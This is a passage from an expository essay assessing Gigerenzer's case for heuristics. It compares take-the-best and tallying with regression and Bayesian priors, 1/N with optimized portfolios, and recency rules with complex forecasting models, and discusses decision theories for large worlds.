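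These averages don't show that take-the-best generally predicts better, though it could still win on particular data sets. But the gap is under half a percentage point, which is remarkable for a rule that stops at one cue. Tallying came last here but was usually the most accurate method with very few training comparisons. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) describes a similar reversal. A probabilistic version of take-the-best beat logistic regression on three of four data sets. On the fourth, which had many more cases, logistic regression won at every training size except the smallest.

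### Losing without bias

Gigerenzer and Brighton attribute take-the-best's success to its disregard of dependencies between cues. They support this by comparing it with a "greedy" version that accounts for them. The greedy version picks the most valid cue, sets aside the comparisons that cue decides, recalculates the validity of the other cues on the remaining comparisons, and repeats. On the German cities, it fits known data slightly better than take-the-best (75.6% correct against 74.2%). On new cases, it does worse than take-the-best and falls to about the level of the more complex methods.

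To separate bias from variance, Gigerenzer and Brighton needed environments in which they knew the truth, and they used two kinds. Binary environments follow the pattern of the eight objects in the table above, with uncorrelated cues. In Guttman environments, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman, each object has all the 1s of the object below it and one more. With five cues, the lowest object has the profile 0,0,0,0,1 and the highest has 1,1,1,1,1. Every cue has a validity of 1.0, and the cues are highly correlated.

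Take-the-best predicted better than its greedy version in the Guttman environment and worse in the binary one. It was unbiased in both, and almost all of the difference between the two rules came from variance. Proving that a rule is unbiased in an environment therefore doesn't show that it will predict well there.

The table may explain why take-the-best lost in the binary environment. Cues 2 and 3 have validities of 0.75 and 0.625, and a small sample can easily reverse their order. But among the pairs that cue 1 leaves undecided, cue 2 is right in 8 cases out of 8 and cue 3 in 6 out of 8. The greedy version therefore has to detect a gap of 0.25, while take-the-best has to detect one of 0.125. In a Guttman environment the cues are equally valid from the start, so there is no such gap to detect. The greedy version still bases its later estimates on fewer comparisons, so those estimates are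 less stable.

In real environments, take-the-best seems to do better in this comparison. Şimşek and Buckmann found no difference between the two versions in 22 of their 63 data sets. In another 35, take-the-best was better at some sample sizes and never worse.

### The Bayesian reply

Many psychologists model thinking as approximate Bayesian inference, in which a person starts with prior probabilities and updates them on the evidence. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) says that these psychologists and researchers who study heuristics have largely failed to address each other's arguments. Taken literally, Bayesian models imply that more evidence cannot hurt, whereas less-is-more effects seem to show that it can.

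The commuter's case shows how both could be right. She has been choosing between ignoring her four trips and trusting them completely, but she could also multiply their average by some factor *c* between 0 and 1, which statisticians call shrinkage. Her squared error is then

(1 − *c*)² × 1² + *c*² × 2.25,

where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The best factor is 1 / 3.25, or about 0.31, which gives an error of 0.69. This beats both the 1 from ignoring the data and the 2.25 from trusting them. Ignoring the trips was better than using them badly, but using them well is better still.

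To calculate the factor of 0.31, however, she needs the true average, which is what she is trying to find. A Bayesian uses a prior instead. Suppose that before any trips she thinks the average saving is probably near 0, and represents this belief with a bell curve of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Updating on four trips then multiplies their average by the same 0.31. By her own probabilities, she can never expect to do better by ignoring free data.

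That guarantee depends on her prior, which can be consistent and still be wrong. If the true saving is 0.2 minutes, the factor of 0.31 gives an error of 0.23, while always guessing 0 gives 0.04. But the prior doesn't have to be perfect. If the true saving is 1 minute, any factor above 0 and below about 0.62 gives a smaller error than ignoring the four trips.

The factor shrinks as her prior narrows. As the prior's standard deviation approaches zero, her guess approaches 0 regardless of the data from her trips. In this sense, the rule that ignores data is the limiting case of Bayesian inference as the prior becomes infinitely strong.

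### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues prove that tallying and take-the-best can be understood in the same way. Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimize

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w*‖²,

where *y* holds the outcomes and *X* the cues. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data. The second penalizes large weights, and θ sets the strength of the penalty. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior that the weights are near zero.

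Parpart and colleagues also assume that the person already knows each cue's direction. As the prior grows stronger, all the weights shrink toward zero, but their ratios approach 1. Only the weights' relative sizes matter when choosing between two objects, so the method ends up counting cues equally, which is tallying. A second model has a prior that suppresses correlations between cues. When this prior is at full strength, the model becomes take-the-best or tallying, depending on the decision rule. When it is at zero strength, the model makes the same decisions as ordinary regression.

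Parpart and colleagues then tested the range between these extremes on the 20 data sets previously used to argue for heuristics. They trained the first model on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons (two data sets were too small for 115) and repeated each test with 1,000 random splits. A prior of intermediate strength did best in all 20 data sets at every training size. The second model also did best at intermediate strengths in all 20. They conclude that ignoring information completely is rarely, if ever, best.

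In the first model's comparison, regression beat tallying when both methods were given the cue directions, so much of tallying's usual advantage seems to come from cases in which regression gets a direction wrong. But Parpart and colleagues took the directions from the full data set, including the cases used for testing. People may often know such directions, for example that extra bedrooms raise a house's price, but assuming that they do is still generous. The second model doesn't need this assumption because it learns the directions from the training sample.

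Choosing the strength of the prior is a harder problem. Parpart and colleagues plotted accuracy on the test cases for every strength, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate one. This shows that a better rule than the heuristic exists, but not that a person with ten comparisons could have identified it. She would have to choose a strength before seeing the test cases, and ten comparisons provide little evidence for that choice.

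Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, offer a partial answer. Ridge regression shrinks the weights toward zero, while their method shrinks them toward a heuristic's weights. Its penalty is θ‖*w* − *w*₀‖², where *w*₀ contains the weights of take-the-best or tallying, learned from the same training data. They trained the models on 50 comparisons from each of the 20 data sets. Ridge regression did well overall but became less accurate when the penalty was too strong. The versions with heuristic priors remained accurate at every strength, because even a very strong penalty could only turn them into the heuristic. Shrinking toward regression weights shuffled among the cues did not give the same protection, so the protection depended on which weights the prior contained.

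Gigerenzer and Brighton accept part of this reply. They cite ridge regression, which uses every cue, as an example of how bias can improve prediction. The bias-variance argument therefore supports limiting how closely a model fits a small sample, and ignoring information is only one way to do that. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) makes the related point that bias has only relative value in this trade-off, because a model with equally low variance and less bias would generally be preferable.

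Defenders of heuristics have not accepted the Bayesian account. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026), which applies ecological rationality to the design of an AI assistant, objects that the account covers only some basic heuristics in simple problems, assumes knowledge of states and outcomes, gives no insight into how people make decisions, and doesn't explain less-is-more effects under uncertainty. The complaint about process is fair, since a proof that two methods give the same answers doesn't show which one a person uses. The complaint about less-is-more effects is weaker, because Parpart and colleagues reproduced those effects in the 20 data sets when both heuristics and regression had to learn the cue directions, and they attribute them to regression's lack of a prior. Their explanation doesn't cover unforeseen states, but the 20 data sets don't test heuristics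 against such states either.

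## Whether the results carry over to large worlds

Gigerenzer's conclusion about rationality nevertheless holds only if heuristics do well where people cannot list what might happen. Together, his papers make the following argument.

1. Expected utility theory is justified only in small worlds.
2. Most important problems lie outside small worlds.
3. Nobody can identify an optimal act there.
4. Heuristics do well there.
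5. Heuristics therefore supply the norm there.

The first premise depends on Gigerenzer's disputed reading of Savage. On the second, he admits that nobody can calculate how common uncertainty is, because that would require a list of every problem a person could face, so he relies on examples. Medicine and finance seem at least as uncertain as planning a picnic, and writers on the axioms seldom work through a detailed real case.

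Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people can tell which heuristic suits their situation and if heuristics do better than other methods designed for large worlds.

### What cross-validation tests

In a cross-validation test, the researcher fixes the cues, the objects and the quantity to predict in advance. The training and test cases come from the same population, so a cue that predicts city size in one set will also predict it in the other, apart from chance differences. Gigerenzer himself calls estimation from random samples of a stable population "a minimal form of uncertainty". Success in these tests is therefore evidence of how well a method predicts from small samples, but not of how well it handles unforeseen states.

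Gigerenzer and Brighton nevertheless conclude that a mind with biased heuristics works well "where the future may change in unforeseen ways". One might defend this conclusion by arguing that old data lose value when the world changes, so ignoring them should help even more.

Whether the results carry over to large worlds depends on what changes. Suppose one person relies on a single cue that is right 80% of the time, and another takes a majority vote of five independent cues that are each right 70% of the time. The vote is right about 84% of the time. Now suppose one cue reverses, so it is right only as often as it used to be wrong. The first person's accuracy falls to 20% if that was her only cue, while the vote's accuracy falls only to 73% if it was one of the five. Both people use heuristics, so a changing world doesn't favor heuristics as a class.

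### Equal shares against optimized portfolios

Investment data provide a harder test, because markets change over time. The 1/N rule divides money equally among N assets. The standard alternative, the mean-variance portfolio, sets each asset's share using estimates of the assets' expected returns, the variability of those returns and the correlations between them. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for this method but, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton, used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

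DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets. The models used ten years of returns to choose a portfolio for the next month, after which the ten-year window moved forward by a month. No model consistently beat 1/N on any of three measures:

- the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of returns
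- the certainty equivalent, which is the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio
- turnover, which is the amount of trading required

Gigerenzer and Brighton report that 1/N ranked first of the 15 methods on certainty equivalents, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), uses two nearly identical assets to show what goes wrong with optimization. Each has an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The right shares are 50% each. But if an investor estimates the first asset's expected return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of her money into the first asset and −535% into the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it. DeMiguel and colleagues calculate that the basic mean-variance method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000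 with 50.

Those figures assume that the market's averages and correlations never change. The explanation is therefore estimation error, which would make the optimizer do worse than 1/N even in a stable market. DeMiguel and colleagues also say they use 1/N as a benchmark and don't advocate it as a strategy.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames the optimizers' poor results on the short, moving windows. After five bad years for stocks, a model can forecast that cash will keep beating them. Kritzman and colleagues built more than 50,000 portfolios from 13 data sets. Some were built only to minimize variance, without using expected returns. Others estimated each asset's expected return from a long-run average fixed before the test, or from a sample that grew over time. These portfolios usually beat 1/N. Kritzman and colleagues restated their case in 2025,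 saying that the studies favoring 1/N had extrapolated from five years of returns, although the main test by DeMiguel and colleagues used ten.

Kritzman's portfolios also ignore information, such as recent returns, so this dispute is partly about what to ignore. An investor with information beyond past prices has a further reason to optimize. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that even modest forecasting ability makes mean-variance methods worthwhile.

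Later tests have been inconclusive. Bowei Li used 6,000 sampled data sets to test 13 rules that researchers had presented as better than 1/N. None beat it consistently, and they did significantly better in at most 10% of the data sets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original study on six data sets with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat 1/N throughout. But rival strategies did significantly better 19 times on the Sharpe ratio, up from 5 in the original study, and 12 times on certainty equivalents, up from 2. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to higher volatility in a period that included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Their explanation is in tension with the view that simple rules do best in turbulent times.

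Two recent papers give conditions under which equal weights should succeed. In *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive, and How to Beat It?*, Yuan and Zhou prove that 1/N becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives returns and the remaining risks can be diversified away. With few assets, combining 1/N with an estimated portfolio does better. In *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of how to weight 13 forecasts of US stock returns. Equal weights minimize the variance of the combined error exactly when the sum of a forecast's error variance and its covariances with the other forecasts' errors is the same for every forecast.

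Feng and colleagues' method moves toward equal weights when the data support them. For forecasts one month ahead, it beat the historical average even when neither equal weights nor optimized weights did. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the optimized weights did best. As with Parpart's priors, the best rule often lies between the heuristic and full optimization.

### Customers and influenza

The nine-month customer rule has a better record against a more complex model. In *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2008), Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared it with the Pareto/NBD model, which estimates each customer's probability of buying again from the timing and number of past purchases. The rule correctly classified 83% of an apparel retailer's customers and 77% of an airline's, while the model correctly classified 75% and 74%. A six-month version for an online CD seller tied with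 the model at 77%. The model was better at predicting the total purchases of all customers.

The rule has no parameters to estimate, so it cannot overfit. But the number nine came from managers with experience in their industry. The rule relies on that earlier experience even though it ignores most of the current record, and a manager in a new industry would have no such number to use.

The influenza study involves a more obvious change in the environment. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were flu-related. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) found it less accurate than a recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share will equal the most recent one on record. Gigerenzer writes in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data* (Behavioral Scientist) that Google's model underestimated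 the spread of flu when swine flu broke out unexpectedly in 2009. Google updated the model three times and shut it down in 2015.

This isn't a less-is-more effect by Gigerenzer's definition, which requires the more accurate method to use only part of the information that its rival uses. For most of the time it ran, Google's model left out the latest official figures, which are all the heuristic uses. David Lazer and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, had already shown that a model using past official figures beat Google's. A model that combined both sources had an average error about a quarter lower than the one using official figures alone, so the searches did contain useful information.

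Jennifer Castle's *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* argues that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. The recency heuristic recovers quickly from a surprise because each forecast starts from the newest figure. A rule that always predicted the same number would be simpler still, but its forecasts would never recover. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues proposed a second heuristic, which projects the latest trend forward. This second heuristic shows that a simple rule can adapt in more than one way, but it doesn't show that complex models can't adapt.

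In *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), Gigerenzer generalizes from such cases to a stable-world principle, which applies his distinction between risk and uncertainty to machines. He argues that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty.

The principle is too strong if it means that simple rules generally predict better when conditions change. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States against a naive baseline centered on the latest weekly count, which is nearly the recency heuristic. Two-thirds of the models were more accurate than the baseline. The most consistently accurate forecast was an ensemble of complex models. For most of the period, it combined them by a simple rule, taking the median of their predictions and so giving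 no model extra weight.

None of these studies tests a decision in which relevant outcomes were missing from the list. Returns, repeat purchases and doctor visits were all defined in advance, though how well the past predicted them could change. That makes the studies closer to a large world than the cross-validation tests are. They are still much simpler than Savage's example of planning a picnic, where the possible outcomes cannot all be listed in advance.

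### How to choose a heuristic

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three principles by which people select heuristics, while admitting that nobody fully understands the process.

Memory limits which heuristics a person can use. Someone betting on a tennis match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo can use the recognition heuristic only if she has heard of just one of them. If she has heard of both but knows nothing else, she can pick the name that comes to mind faster. If she knows facts about both, she can use take-the-best. People also learn from feedback, returning to heuristics that have worked before, and they respond to the structure of the environment. In one experiment, 89% of participants relied on recognition to judge the populations of Swiss cities, which it predicts well, but only 54% relied on it to judge the cities' distance from Interlaken, which it barely predicts.

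These principles help least in the cases where the argument most depends on them. What a person remembers can limit them to one heuristic, even if it has stopped working. Feedback can't guide a first attempt because it requires known results from similar decisions. Responding to the environment requires some knowledge of it.

Gigerenzer's conditional norm for take-the-best raises the same difficulty. One condition under which he recommends take-the-best over a linear model is dominance, where one object is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. Another is a pattern of weights like the earlier 4, 2 and 1. He cites Özgür Şimşek's study of 51 data sets, in half of which at least one of his conditions held in 90% or more of the comparisons.

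Under these conditions, take-the-best and a linear model with the same cue order make the same choice. The 90% figure therefore shows how often it makes no difference which one a person uses, provided she has the right order. She can check for dominance by looking at the two objects if she knows which way each cue points, but she can't check the weights without already knowing them.

Gigerenzer says that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics that evolution and learning have fitted to their environment. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Maria Otworowska and colleagues built a formal model of this fitting process and proved that it is intractable. On the standard assumption that P does not equal NP, no efficient procedure can find a suitable toolbox for every environment that has one.

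Patricia Rich and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, use this result to challenge Gigerenzer's own appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". If nothing can reliably fit a toolbox to its environment, the advice to use well-fitted heuristics faces the same objection as the advice to optimize, since the right heuristic may be easy to apply but hard to find. They show that the problem remains even if the toolbox only has to meet a minimal standard of success, and that several plausible extra assumptions don't remove it.

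A defender can reply that intractability concerns guarantees across all possible environments, while evolution had to succeed only in the actual one, without any guarantee, and real environments may be unusually easy. This reply is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, intractability alone doesn't rule out approximate optimization either. Scheduling problems that are intractable in general often have easy instances or good approximate solutions.

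### Other theories for large worlds

If expected utility theory fails in large worlds, heuristics are not the only alternative. A person can use a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which lets her use all her information without pretending to know more than she does. Suppose the cook has the same utilities as before and thinks the chance that a stranger's egg is rotten is between 0.05 and 0.4. As that chance rises across this range, the expected utility of breaking the egg into the bowl falls from 9.5 to 6, that of breaking it into the saucer falls from 8.9 to 8.2, and that of throwing it away rises from 7.05 to 7.4. Under a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989, she chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is breaking the egg into the saucer.

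Binmore proposes a smaller change in *A Minimal Extension of Bayesian Decision Theory* (2016). He gives an event a lower and an upper probability and takes a weighted average of them. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Binmore argues for equal weights, which give 1/3, the same as the probability of red. A person who follows this rule is indifferent between betting on red and on black.

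Both proposals deal with unknown probabilities, but they still need a list of events. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) address unforeseen possibilities with "reverse Bayesianism". When a person discovers a new state, she takes some probability away from the old states but keeps their relative likelihoods the same. If she thought rain half as likely as sunshine before she learned about wasps, she still does afterwards. The theory doesn't explain how to prepare for a surprise before it happens.

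Heuristics have an advantage here, because a person can often use one without listing what might happen. A picnicker who packs whatever she packed last time doesn't need to have thought of wasps. But a usable heuristic may still work badly, and evidence for it may also support one of its rivals. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a proof that a cautious optimizer, who guards against errors in her probabilities, moves toward 1/N as her doubts grow without limit. The success of 1/N is therefore not enough to choose between heuristics and cautious optimization. It does count against some milder forms of caution, since DeMiguel and colleagues tested one such model and found that it didn't outperform 1/N.

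### What inconsistency costs

Heuristics can also lead to inconsistent choices. If inconsistency costs people money, that is a reason to keep the axioms even in large worlds. Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig (2016) looked for such costs in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, the review that found no cases of people repeatedly losing money through circular preferences. They also examined preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Of more than 1,000 articles on the subject, only four tested whether reversals cost people anything. In those studies, the reversals and their costs largely disappeared when people received financial feedback or when others traded against their inconsistencies.

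Gigerenzer takes this as a sign that inconsistency does little damage. But a defender of the axioms would also hope that people become consistent once inconsistency costs them money. The finding suggests that the costs don't last, partly because people act to avoid them.

He also cites a survey of 133 economists about prostate cancer screening. Those with more consistent beliefs did not have more true beliefs, and the most consistent economist had the largest number of false ones. This counts against using consistency as a sign of accuracy, but Savage's axioms do not imply that consistent beliefs are accurate.

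In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer extends the conclusion to income, health, happiness and length of life, for which the review found little or no evidence of harm. He concedes there and again in 2019 that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. This concession matters a good deal because only four of the articles on preference reversals tested for costs.
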